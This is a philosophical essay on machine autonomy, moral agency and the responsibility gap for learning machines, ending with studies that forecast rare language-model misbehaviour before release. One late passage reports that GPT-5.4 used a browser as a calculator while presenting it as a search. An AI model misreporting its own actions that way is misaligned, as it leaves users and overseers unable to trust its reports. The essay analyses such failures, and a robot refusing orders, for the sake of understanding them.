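*Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a chapter in a 2012 collection on Floridi's philosophy of technology, criticises all three conditions. It argues that there are no natural levels of abstraction and that the level at which Floridi and Sanders identify moral agents is too artificial and too simple. Floridi sometimes calls his levels natural, including the one at which dictation software that learns a user's voice counts as an agent. The criticism is therefore fair, although he could stop calling the level natural and defend it by its purpose.

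One contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) defends the conditions because they describe agents in quantitative terms and as systems of causes and effects, which engineers can work with. The contributor argues that a broad technical notion of agency may be right for building artificial agents, even if it seems too broad to a philosopher. But the contributor doesn't think the conditions show that machines and people are moral agents in the same sense, and warns against treating the two as essentially equal.

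In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi considers the objection that he confuses being autonomous and moral at a level of abstraction with being autonomous and moral without qualification. He replies that artificial agents are autonomous moral agents at exactly the level required. The question, he says, is whether anyone can offer a better level, and "hand-waving or feet-stomping is not an alternative". He also argues that critics who define autonomous agency in terms of freedom and intentionality are explaining something obscure by something more obscure.

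He can fairly ask for an alternative, but critics can offer one without claiming to see into anyone's mind. They could also record whether the agent ever questions the standard by which it judges its actions, and whether it changes that standard when given a good reason. We can often observe this in people, as in Hakli and Mäkelä's story of the mercenary who became a peace activist. At this level, Alice would still count as an autonomous agent, but Menace would not, because no number of games could lead it to question whether winning matters.

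### Independence from the designer

A system can change state without a stimulus even if it has no independence from its designer. The engineer who built the shop door set it to close after ten seconds and to wait one second longer after each accident. The engineer could have predicted every movement from a record of who came in and when. But the door meets all three conditions for a customer who doesn't know how it works.

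The condition does not even guarantee independence from an operator. Between commands, a rover on Mars may advance its clock and run down its battery, and so change state without a stimulus, even if people on Earth decide everywhere it goes. Nobody steers the simple vacuum cleaner in Russell and Norvig's textbook, but it moves only in response to what its sensors detect. If we treat those readings as inputs, it may never change state without a stimulus. So neither this condition nor Sullins's implies the other.

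In the 2004 wording, as quoted in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), autonomy gives an agent only "a certain degree of complexity and independence from its environment". In 2013, Floridi adds that it gives the agent some independence from the people who build it. His example is the chess computer Deep Blue. He says it learned from so many games that its programmers couldn't explain in chess terms how it played, and that they were therefore only indirectly responsible for its win. But this example concerns learning and the limits of the programmers' understanding, not changing state without a stimulus, so it doesn't support his addition to the definition of autonomy.

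Adaptability comes closer to independence from a programmer, since nobody specified that Menace should play the centre 47% of the time. But Michie supplied the procedure that produced this figure and decided that winning was better than losing. If he had instead added three beads after a defeat and removed one after a win, Menace would have learned to lose.

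## Is acting without supervision the same as moral autonomy?

In an online discussion of Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy remarked that acting independently is not the same as acting autonomously. He wanted machines that, without supervision, do what a wise or virtuous person would do, but he didn't ask that they govern themselves. His remark matches the distinction between operational and moral autonomy. A robot that patrols a museum alone overnight has considerable operational autonomy. It would have moral autonomy only if it could consider whether the museum ought to own the objects the robot guards, and could change its aims as a result.

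Some of the people who wanted to build moral machines in the 2000s saw this difference and postponed the harder part of the problem. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, began with driverless trains, which already ran at airports and on the Copenhagen Metro but were "ethically oblivious". They imagined an out-of-control train whose computer has detected five railway workers on one track and a child on the other, and asked whether we would want the computer to take this into account.

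They put off the question of whether a machine could be genuinely autonomous and gave engineers the more modest task of making machines act as if they were moral agents. But they also wrote that these machines must be "self-governing", meaning able to assess whether the available options are ethically acceptable. A train with this ability would judge the two tracks by some standard, without needing to be able to judge the standard itself.

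Allen and colleagues also wondered whether a machine should hand the decision to a human controller if all its options might cause harm, and whether a machine that did so would be autonomous enough. By the engineers' measure it would be less autonomous, because it would need a person more often. We don't judge people this way. A junior doctor who calls the consultant for help is as much in charge of her own principles as one who carries on alone, and she may well have better judgement.

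### Two scales and three stages

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen developed a more detailed scheme in their book *Moral Machines* (2008), which places technology on scales of autonomy and ethical sensitivity. In Yale Scientific magazine's description of Wallach's version, autonomy is what the technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity is what inputs it can use to make decisions. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat is sensitive to temperature and can turn on a furnace or a fan. But temperature matters morally only in some places, such as a ward for premature babies, so the thermostat's sensitivity may just mean that it has a sensor. A scale of *ethical* sensitivity should measure how well a machine responds to things like harm, consent and promises.

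The scheme also has three stages. In operational morality, the designers have already settled the moral choices. They can anticipate every situation the machine will meet and program a response to each. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy that draws on the book, say that the people who design and deploy such a robot completely control its actions.

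At the stage of functional morality, the machine itself can assess moral considerations and respond to them. Lin and colleagues expect many robots to need this ability, because they will have more autonomy and meet situations their designers could not anticipate. A review of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews approves of the book's focus on this stage. Functional morality requires an agent to regulate its behaviour in light of the harm it may cause and the duties it may neglect. This is less than full conscious moral agency, which is the last stage, at the far end of both scales.

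Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, uses the first four examples in this table to explain the scheme. The human adult completes it.

| Example | Autonomy | Ethical sensitivity | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | None | None | None |
| Child safety lock | None | Some | Operational morality |
| Autopilot | High | Little or none | Functional morality |
| MedEthEx, a decision aid for clinicians | Little or none | High | Functional morality |
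| Human adult | High | High | Full moral agency |

An autopilot can fly an aircraft for hours without anyone touching the controls, but it can't tell whether the cargo is medicine or cluster bombs. MedEthEx, which Misselhorn describes as a learning program in medical ethics, does respond to morally important features of a case, but a doctor decides what to do. Formosa and Ryan call it an "oracle bot" that can advise family doctors on how to weigh privacy against a duty of care.

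The autopilot is an odd example of functional morality. If functional morality requires a capacity to assess moral challenges, a machine with no ethical sensitivity can't have it. Engineers could limit how steeply the autopilot turns so that it doesn't frighten passengers, but then the engineers would have made the moral choice, which is operational morality. Yale Scientific reports Wallach's view that even the most advanced machines at the time had only operational morality. Misselhorn doubts that functional morality, as Wallach and Allen define it, has to involve agency.

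A decision aid can become more autonomous in practice while its software stays the same. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* describes hospital software that gives doctors information about high-risk patients, and another program that helps them obtain informed consent. One worry is that doctors may become reluctant to overrule the machine's advice, because if they do and the patient dies, the patient's lawyers may find a computer record of the advice. The article predicts that people will then come to rely on these aids as autonomous decision-makers. That change in doctors' behavior would hardly bring the program any closer to assessing its own principles.

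Neither scale directly measures whether an agent can question its goals. Autonomy measures how much the agent can do by itself, and sensitivity measures how much it takes into account. A human adult scores high on both, but she can also decide that her job isn't worth doing. If full moral agency includes this ability, either the ability must come with high autonomy and high sensitivity, or the scheme needs a third scale.

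### Landmines, soldiers and the Navy study

Lin and colleagues define a machine as autonomous if, once activated, it can operate in the real world without any form of external control for extended periods, in at least some areas of operation. They say they aren't concerned with the questions philosophers usually link to autonomy, such as moral responsibility, free will and personhood.

Patrick Hew, an Australian defence scientist, proposed measuring a system's autonomy by how long it runs before checking back with a human. By this measure, a fully remote-controlled robot has no autonomy, while an armed landmine has infinite autonomy because it never checks back. Lin and colleagues accept that this measure may be useful in technical discussions, but they think it is legally and ethically incoherent to call a landmine or a toaster autonomous. They say that ethical issues arise from a system's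 ability to make unforeseen or undesirable choices.

But a landmine seems to meet much of their definition, since it can lie in a field for decades with nobody controlling it. They could exclude it because they also require a robot to think, but they explain thinking partly as having some degree of autonomy and appearing to deliberate. The two definitions therefore depend on each other, and neither makes clear what the landmine lacks.

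If a program counts as external control, no robot is autonomous. Lin and colleagues avoid this result by leaving programmers and designers out of the chain of causes, so that a robot can be autonomous even if its program determines what it will do in given conditions. This keeps the term "autonomous" useful for a navy, but it makes the robot's independence from its programmers true by definition, so we can't use that independence as evidence that the robot governs itself.

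In a footnote, they place living things and machines on a single spectrum of autonomy. Bacteria are at the bottom; children, some animals and some robots are in the middle; and fully autonomous moral agents are at the top. Freedom from external control can't explain this order, since bacteria have more of it than a toddler. The toddler ranks higher because of what she can understand and decide, which is more relevant to moral autonomy.

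Lin and colleagues present Kant's categorical imperative as one possible source of rules for robots. It commands agents to act only on principles they could will as universal laws. But installing this rule would not make a robot autonomous in Kant's sense, because the robot would be following a law its programmers had chosen from several ethical theories.

A navy may not want a robot with moral autonomy. Lin and colleagues say that the American military's code of ethics would be the standard for its robots, and they worry that a robot might refuse an otherwise legitimate order. A robot that can revise its principles might well do so.

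St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018), in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a note for the US Army Research Laboratory, say that soldiers have significant autonomy within the chain of command. A commander gives a soldier a problem and some resources, and the soldier can develop and carry out a solution without explicit approval. The army also teaches soldiers a procedure for making ethical decisions, which forbids torturing a prisoner even to get information that would save lives. A robot might one day follow the same procedure, but a soldier can also come to believe that the procedure is inadequate or that the war is wrong.

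Moral autonomy does not require much operational autonomy. A prisoner whose guards watch her day and night, and decide when she eats and sleeps, can still change her mind about whether her crime was wrong. The landmine, by contrast, has a great deal of operational autonomy and no moral autonomy, so the two can't be the same thing, although one might still help to produce the other.

### Autonomy that people hand over

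Some critics of the debate about military robots argue that "autonomy" is a metaphor that keeps people from looking inside the machine. The way designers and developers understand autonomy and build it into a robot shows that people decide which tasks to delegate and within what limits. In 2012, for example, a task force of the US Defense Science Board described an autonomous system as self-governing only within programmed boundaries. On the critics' view, people negotiate autonomy and hand it over to the robot. When a robot does harm, we should therefore ask who let it act without supervision and who set the limits before asking whether the robot is to blame.

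This account fits today's AI agents well. Suppose a shop uses one to handle refunds. In January an employee approves every refund before the agent sends it. In March the employee checks only refunds above £100, and by June a manager just reads a weekly summary. The agent's operational autonomy increases with each change, although its software stays the same. The shop could quickly reverse the increase by having an employee approve every refund again.

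A scale can measure this delegated autonomy by grading AI agents on what their users still do, from approving every step to reading a report afterwards. It helps people decide how closely to watch an agent and whom to ask when something goes wrong. But the refund agent can move from the bottom of the scale to the top without gaining any ability to ask whether the shop's refund policy is fair.

Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, makes delegated autonomy one of three factors in an index for regulators, along with complexity and predictability. The index usefully separates autonomy from unpredictability, and is meant to work with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into risk tiers. Czyszczoń also extends the worry about clinical decision aids to large language models, warning that doctors may defer to them too readily because their answers are fluent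 even when false.

He goes further when he says that designers transfer part of their "normative authority" to a machine that reliably prevents people from breaking rules, such as a cash machine that refuses to pay out more than a customer's balance. He thinks such a machine becomes a kind of author of norms, not merely a cause of events, and that this justifies speaking of moral agency even if it has no moral understanding. But the cash machine only enforces a norm that the bank wrote and can change. It can't change the norm itself or even consider doing so.

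Delegation therefore explains operational autonomy well, but it doesn't show that machines can't have moral autonomy. Parents also decide when a child may walk to school alone, but her judgement about roads and strangers is her own, and it may improve because they let her use it.

### Can one grow into the other?

Whether something similar could happen to a machine is disputed. Wallach's continuum suggests that it could. According to Yale Scientific, he holds that robots gain moral agency as they gain autonomy and sensitivity. Formosa and Ryan similarly think that a program that represents ethical rules but lacks consciousness would be functionally equivalent to a full ethical agent if it could act autonomously in almost any moral situation, including ones nobody designed it for.

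Suppose a care robot's goals are to give medicines on time and to respect its patients' wishes, and a patient asks to skip a dose of painkiller. No fixed ranking of the two goals will suit every patient and every drug. A robot that worked unsupervised for years would meet hundreds of these conflicts. If it were sensitive enough to notice why it had handled some of them badly, it might give less weight to punctuality, and later perhaps reconsider what punctuality is for. People often question their goals in much the same way, after pursuing them has caused trouble.

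Those who believe in this kind of growth must show that it doesn't stop too early. The robot needs another standard, such as the patients' comfort, to decide that punctuality matters less. It doesn't have to question all its standards at once, which no person can do either. But if one goal it can never examine determines all the others, the robot has only become better at pursuing that goal.

The opposing view is that acting without supervision differs in kind from moral autonomy. The simplest argument for this is that no amount of unsupervised operation would produce moral autonomy. A dishwasher that has run unattended for thirty years is no closer to questioning its task. This is true but a weak objection to Wallach and others who expect moral agency to grow, since they rely on moral sensitivity as well as freedom from supervision.

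In *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), Stahl accepted that machines already act autonomously, in the sense that they deal with people without specific instructions for each interaction. His examples include cash machines and the Mars Pathfinder robot, which needed a high degree of autonomy because nobody could control it in real time. But he denied that computers were moral agents, because they process data without grasping what it means. He thought that grasping meaning requires, among other things, a physical existence in the world. On this view, longer missions would not have made Pathfinder a moral agent. However, his conclusion is about computers "in their current form", so it doesn't rule out later ones developing that understanding.

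St Amant and colleagues suggest that caring is what robots lack. They borrow computer scientist Drew McDermott's example of a completely autonomous robot that can make an informed choice between morally important options but doesn't care what is at stake. They compare it to a man called John, who acts freely and knows right from wrong but cares about nothing. We would worry about John even if he had always been a model citizen.

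Caring may also lead people to question their goals, since someone who didn't mind how things turned out would have little reason to reconsider them. Today's robots don't care, but to establish a difference in kind, one would have to show that no amount of added sensitivity and experience could produce caring, or that something else makes moral autonomy impossible for robots. St Amant and colleagues don't try to show this, and limit their claim to robots now and in the foreseeable future.

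Moral sensitivity probably matters more for moral autonomy than operational autonomy does. A very sensitive machine would notice considerations that count against its own goals. If noticing them could lead it to change those goals, its moral autonomy would come mainly from its sensitivity, and freedom from supervision would provide only experience and the opportunity to act. But a machine might notice them without being able to change anything. A care robot, for example, might record that its schedule is distressing a patient and then keep to the schedule. Such a machine could have high operational autonomy and high sensitivity without any moral autonomy, so Wallach and Allen's scheme seems to need a third scale for an agent's power over its own goals.

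The machines Dancy wanted could also be very sensitive without this power. He thought people judge whether someone was negligent case by case, without general criteria, and that neural networks might learn to make these judgements from examples, as children do under guidance. Engineers might then copy the skill from one machine to another. He asked only that the machine choose the appropriate option, and said it need not have the concept of appropriateness or feel regret about duties it couldn't fulfil. Allen replied that general considerations such as overall welfare are still useful as rules of thumb, but he agreed that ethical theories don't supply rules for every case. A care robot built this way might treat patients very well even if it couldn't question its goals, and its owners might never wish that it could.

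This ability would be hard to test by conversation, because a machine could talk well about fairness and still pursue whatever goal somebody gave it. Stahl discusses one such test, the Moral Turing Test, which Allen and others proposed in 2000. Human judges discuss morality with a person and a machine, and the machine counts as a moral agent if the judges can't identify it more often than chance.

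A better test of moral autonomy would be to take away the machine's operational autonomy. If the shop went back to approving every refund, an employee doing the same job could still think the policy was unfair and try to get it changed. A language model can criticise a refund policy when asked, so criticism alone would prove little. To pass, the refund agent would have to object without prompting, apply the same reasons to policies it had not been trained to criticise, and change its goals because of those reasons.

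## Does learning put a machine beyond its designers' prediction and control?

A machine might be beyond its designers' control even if it never questions a goal. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning is enough to put it beyond their control. He claimed that we can no longer justly hold the makers and users of a learning machine responsible for everything it does, but he didn't try to show that the machine is a moral agent.

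He started from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. An operating manual lists what a machine will do in normal use, which lets the manufacturer hand control over to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally do that. But nobody can write a complete manual for a machine whose rules will change after the sale.

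His argument has six steps:

1. The people who make, program and operate a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation, even in normal use.
2. People who cannot predict what a machine will do in a situation do not have enough control over what it does there.
3. A person is responsible for something only if that person has control over it.
4. So none of these people is responsible when the machine does harm that they could not predict.
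5. Nobody else is responsible for that harm either.
6. So there are harms for which we cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, call the principle in step 3 the control requirement. On Matthias's strict interpretation, a responsible person must know the particular facts surrounding the action and be able to choose freely between suitable alternatives on the basis of those facts. Philosophers usually treat knowledge and control as separate conditions, as in the case of John and the treadmill. Matthias makes knowledge part of control, so failing to predict the machine counts as failing to control it.

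He also thought society could not realistically give up these machines, because traffic control, medical diagnosis and planetary exploration seemed too complicated for fixed programs that people can fully check.

### The rover and the lift

Matthias first describes a Mars rover that a technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm obscures the view, and the rover falls into a hole. The technician has too little control to be responsible, and nobody else is responsible. Society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost, for instance through taxes or insurance.

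He then imagines a rover that steers itself and learns. It stores a video image of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was. When it next sees similar ground, it uses the estimate to decide whether to go around. This rover falls into a hole too, but no operator's command sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly implemented, and that it was reasonable to expect similar ground to produce similar images. The rover relied on images it had collected on Mars, which were not part of the original program.

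Learning matters less in this example than it seems to. The first rover learned nothing, and nobody was responsible for losing it either. The second rover's programmer relied on an assumption about how ground looks on video, which engineers could test in a desert before launch. If they tested it properly, they have the ordinary excuse of having taken reasonable care. If they didn't, it is hard to see how the rover's later experience on Mars excuses them.

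The lift is a better case for Matthias. Some office towers already had lifts that used neural networks and trial and error to reduce waiting times. He imagines that one of them leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer says that the lift had changed its own settings to suit the building's traffic, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented the delay. There might even be a mathematical proof that the lift will eventually reach the lowest overall waiting time, but it wouldn't show who will wait in the meantime. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he sets this aside as a different point. It may be the most important one.

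Matthias's two other cases are a lung cancer detector and a robot dog. Engineers designed the detector for places without an experienced pathologist, and they made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Matthias says the programmer isn't responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the machine's limits. But the programmer expected false alarms and chose them as the lesser evil, so unpredictability isn't the reason. The robot dog, an imaginary improved version of Sony's AIBO, learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child.

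### What the programmer loses

Matthias supports his first two steps with a history of programming, in which the programmer gradually turns from a "coder" into a "creator of software organisms".

| Technique | How it works | What the programmer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written code | The programmer writes every statement. | Nothing. She can find and fix every error. |
| Symbolic system | The programmer supplies facts and rules, and the system searches for conclusions. | Control over the order of the steps. She can still read and correct the facts and rules. |
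| Neural network | Training on examples gradually adjusts a large set of numerical weights. | Readable facts and rules. She has to test the network to find out what it has learned. |
| Reinforcement learning | The system improves by trial and error while it is in use. | A finished version to test, and the option of removing every error. |
| Genetic programming | Programs vary, combine and survive according to their success. | Authorship of the program. |
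| Mobile agent | The software or robot acts far from its maker. | The chance to notice a fault in time and step in. |

Errors become necessary with reinforcement learning. If a week-long conference takes place on the 34th floor, idle lifts should learn to wait there, then unlearn this when the conference ends. A system can only learn this way by trying things that sometimes turn out badly, so a programmer who prevented every error would also prevent the learning.

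Matthias overstates how much control designers lose in genetic programming. He illustrates evolution in software with a population of simulated organisms, each carrying a list of left and right turns through a maze. Those that hit the walls too often die, and those that make progress reproduce. In genetic programming, whole programs evolve in a similar way, and he says the designer then loses even the minimal control that came from choosing the symbols and their meanings. But the designer still decides which programs survive, and this largely determines what they are good at.

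Mobile agents don't really belong in the series, because distance has nothing to do with learning. A missile's targeting system with fixed rules also acts where its programmer can't intervene. The series therefore combines different kinds of independence. A neural network is partly independent of explicit instructions, a lift that learns in use is also harder to predict, and a distant agent is independent of an operator's control. Independence from prediction matters most for the argument, and a machine without readable rules can still behave very predictably.

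### What can learning theory guarantee?

Marino and Tamburrini asked whether a learning robot's manual could at least include a guarantee that the robot will probably behave well. They turned to the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a rule is approximately correct if its error rate is below some small number ε. The learner must find such a rule with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for the chance that its examples are unrepresentative, and must do so with a reasonable amount of computation.

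Suppose a tidying robot has to learn which objects on the floor are rubbish. It has 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is right, and it adopts any rule that fits every object in a random, correctly labelled sample. A rule with an error rate above 1% fits one random example with a probability below 0.99, and m examples with a probability below 0.99ᵐ. Fewer than 1,000 rules are this bad, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is below 1,000 × 0.99ᵐ, which is less than 1% once m reaches 1,146. A manufacturer who uses 1,146 examples therefore has at least a 99% chance of getting a robot that mislabels no more than 1% of objects.

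The promise depends on assumptions that Marino and Tamburrini think are often unrealistic, including that the labels are correct and that the candidate rules include a good one. For example, nobody can write down the exact rule a robot should learn for recognising tigers in pictures, so nobody can check that the candidate rules include a close approximation to it.

They add that some simple kinds of rule are provably not PAC-learnable, citing *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (Pitt and Valiant, 1988). One such kind joins two lists of features with "or", as in "(grey and has a trunk) or (small and has tusks)". Pitt and Valiant showed that a fast learner for these rules could also solve the hard problem of giving each item one of two colours so that no group on a given list is all one colour. The result therefore assumes that no fast randomised method can solve problems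 of this kind (R ≠ NP), which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

The result also applies only to a learner that must state its answer in the same form as the rule. In the same paper, Pitt and Valiant prove that learning becomes feasible if the learner may use another form. For any four features:

(a and b) or (c and d) = (a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)

The right-hand side is a list of short conditions that must all hold. A learner can start with every possible short condition and cross out each one that a positive example violates. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* uses this case to show that a class of rules can be hard to learn in one form and easy in another. Pitt and Valiant mention another class of rules that is not learnable if certain cryptographic functions exist, so some limits remain. But a household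 robot doesn't have to state its rule in a prescribed form, and a designer may still be able to predict a learner's behaviour when the learner's problem is hard.

Engineers usually work without a PAC guarantee. They train a system on some examples, test it on others, and treat a good test result as evidence that it will do well in use. One danger is overfitting, which occurs when some other available rule fits the training examples no better than the learned rule but does better over all cases. Marino and Tamburrini quote a textbook report that overfitting reduced the accuracy of one method by 10–25% on most of the problems in an experiment with noisy data.

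Testing on new examples often reveals overfitting, but not if they share the peculiarities of the training examples. If every tiger in both sets of pictures is in a zoo, the robot may learn to recognise cages and still pass the test. Engineers therefore have to assume that their examples are representative. According to Marino and Tamburrini, justifying this assumption seems as difficult as solving the problem of induction, which is to explain why we can justifiably expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones.

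This is a fair point about certainty, but it can't show that designers lack control, because it applies to nearly all engineering. An engineer who tests samples of steel for a bridge also assumes that the rest of the steel is similar, but we don't conclude that she has no control over whether the bridge stands up.

Their observation about the size of errors is more useful. A PAC guarantee limits how often the learner is wrong, but not how much damage its errors do. Manufacturers could give the same guarantee for two tidying robots that each misjudge 1% of objects, even if one leaves bottle tops on the carpet and the other throws away hearing aids.

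Pitt and Valiant offer a partial remedy. They define a stricter kind of learning for cases where a mistake in one direction would be catastrophic. The learner must be likely to find a rule that never makes that mistake. A tidying robot that met this standard might leave rubbish on the floor but would probably never throw away anything valuable. The designers of the cancer detector had a similar aim. But somebody has to know beforehand which mistakes are the worst, and the definition doesn't distinguish between mistakes of the same kind that differ in seriousness, such as throwing away a sock and throwing away a passport.

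### Blame and compensation

Marino and Tamburrini accept that manufacturers may be unable to predict what a learning robot will do, but they deny that this leaves a responsibility gap. They think Matthias applies the control requirement too broadly. A lack of control may mean that nobody is morally to blame, but we can still decide who has to answer for the damage. The law already does this for parents, pet owners and factory owners. It also holds producers of goods liable on the principle that whoever takes the profits should bear the losses. In such cases, people start by asking which kinds of damage society can tolerate and how to share the compensation, not who controlled the outcome.

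This answers part of Matthias's argument well, because he treats moral and legal responsibility together and warns that the gap threatens the legal concept of liability. If the robot dog injures a child, a court can make the manufacturer pay for the treatment even if no engineer foresaw the gallop.

Marino and Tamburrini say that parents are liable in certain circumstances if they fail to provide adequate education, care and supervision. But parents control those things, so this looks more like ordinary negligence. The producer who pays because of expected profits is a much clearer example of liability without control.

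Compensation also doesn't settle whether anybody did something wrong, which the injured child's parents may want to know. If Matthias's argument is sound, nobody did, or at least nobody we can justly blame. Later critics have disputed that conclusion too, but the argument has an earlier weakness in the step from unpredictability to lack of control.

### Predicting an act and predicting a type of harm

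Matthias says his notion of control is inspired by a 1998 book by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini 2009), which Fischer later co-wrote, makes that notion much less useful to Matthias. It discusses people who lack control when they do harm but had it earlier. For example, Dan gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are impaired. He couldn't help it at that moment, but he could have stayed sober, and he should have known what drinking might lead to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this derivative responsibility, because we trace it back to a time when the person met the conditions for responsibility.

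Dan didn't need to know which pedestrian he would hit. Fischer and Tognazzini make the same point about Jeff, a character the philosopher Manuel Vargas invented. At 15, Jeff turns himself into a jerk because he thinks it will attract girls. Many years later, he cruelly lays off some employees. At 15, he couldn't have foreseen the layoffs, but he could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly. Fischer and Tognazzini argue that he needs no more foresight than that to be responsible for how he treated the employees.

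The lift manufacturer is in a similar position. It could have predicted that a lift learning by trial and error would sometimes keep somebody waiting far too long, though not that it would strand this executive on this morning. Matthias can hardly deny this, since he argues that errors are unavoidable in such systems, and the manufacturer can know that as well as he can.

The type of harm can't be too broad. If it were enough to foresee that something might go wrong, every manufacturer would be responsible for every accident. Miller, in *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance*, borrows a case from Holly Smith in which an executive asks his secretary to record the blood types of the office staff for his daughter's science project. The secretary reads a spy novel instead. A colleague then has an accident and bleeds to death because nobody knows his blood type. The secretary neglected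 her work, but Miller thinks it would be unfair to blame her for the death, which nobody could have foreseen. The robot dog seems closer to Dan's case than to the secretary's, because "a robot that can change the way it runs may run into a child" describes the danger well enough without mentioning galloping.

Miller also argues that foreseeable harm isn't always enough for blame. A person might take every reasonable step to find out what could happen and still not think of a foreseeable harm. If blameless ignorance is an excuse, as many philosophers believe, this person has one. Miller suggests that philosophers who accept this should blame people only for harm they actually foresaw, or at least harm of a type they foresaw. On this view, the makers of the robot dog may have an excuse if they tested it carefully and nobody thought of a collision, but the makers of the lift have no such excuse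 if they knew it would make errors.

Designers can also control a machine without predicting what it will learn. They could limit the robot dog's speed, or make the lift answer every call within five minutes whatever it has learned. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several AI developers who could not rule out in 2025 that further tests would reveal dangerous capabilities in their new models, so they added stronger safeguards as a precaution.

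Control over the risk does not make the manufacturer blameworthy, however, because we can trace blame back to an earlier decision only if that decision was wrong. If the lifts cut the average wait by half and strand someone once a year, selling them may be justified. Matthias would then be right that nobody is to blame for the missed meeting, but because nobody acted wrongly, not because nobody had control. The philosopher Matt King, to whom Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* responds, thinks recklessness or negligence can explain such cases without tracing. For the lifts, we would then ask whether the company was careless to sell them, given what it knew or should have known.

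### Are statistics a useless answer?

Matthias knew that manufacturers could make statistical predictions, and he dismissed them in a footnote. His example is the claim that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance. He says this is no guarantee against errors and so "not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

But we don't require a guarantee from the makers of other machines. Matthias himself says, in defence of the cancer detector, that no machine is unfailing. If a company has sold 10,000 lifts and his figure is right, it knows that about 300 of them are performing worse than they should. It doesn't know which ones, but it can still control the harm by inspecting the lifts, warning its customers, adding a limit on waiting times or stopping sales.

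He could reasonably complain that the statistic measures the wrong thing. Suppose a group of lifts carries 10,000 passengers a day with an average wait of 30 seconds. If one passenger waits half an hour, the average rises by only about 0.6%, so the lifts could still be within 1% of their best performance on the day the executive missed his meeting. The manufacturer needs an estimate of how often anyone will wait more than, say, ten minutes.

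Developers of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, face this problem on a much larger scale. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to one message in 100,000. A test with 1,000 messages will miss the problem about 99% of the time, but a million messages from users will almost certainly produce at least one such reply, and nobody can predict which message will produce it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast such failures from small tests. For each test question, they estimated the probability p that the model would give a harmful answer, which may be above zero even if every answer observed is safe. They converted p into a score, −log(−log p), and found that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. They could therefore fit a line to the ten riskiest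 questions in a test and extend it to a much larger set. Their forecasts of the risk among 90,000 questions about dangerous substances, based on 900 questions, were within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of cases.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the method assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the test questions, which is the assumption about representative examples that worried Marino and Tamburrini. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports success in forecasting the risk from unseen questions, but it tested this assumption only weakly. It used 309 questions with 25 paraphrases of each, divided at random, so most of the unseen questions were presumably rewordings of ones in the test set.

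In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model from OpenAI's chatbot, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. They then counted how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared these rates with those seen after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

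Williams and colleagues forecast model behavior fairly well across several models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives their median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

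Williams and colleagues badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, a behavior called "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced their largest error to a factor of about 2.5. That estimate is encouraging for OpenAI's engineers, but the error shows that a forecast can fail even when the model hasn't changed.

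The method doesn't help with very rare harms. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million, though it may appear several times a week in a popular product. Developers still have to look for such failures by deliberately trying to provoke them.

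These studies contradict Matthias's claim that statistics are useless, at least for more common harms. A developer who expects 35 deceptive replies per 100,000 can delay the release, retrain the model or accept the risk, and we can ask whether that choice was justified. It would help if developers said in advance what rate they would accept. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers' safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

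Matthias could still object that the forecasts concern a model that developers have trained and can test before release, while his lift goes on learning in the building. A forecast for the lift would become less reliable with every week of new experience. The manufacturer could repeat the forecast each month with the lift's current settings and the building's recent traffic, or stop the learning if the forecasts couldn't keep up. Some harms would still be of a type that no reasonable test would have revealed and no sensible limit would have prevented. His argument may well be right about those, but they are a much smaller group than the harms that nobody predicted one by one.

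## Do designers remain responsible for a machine that changes its own rules?

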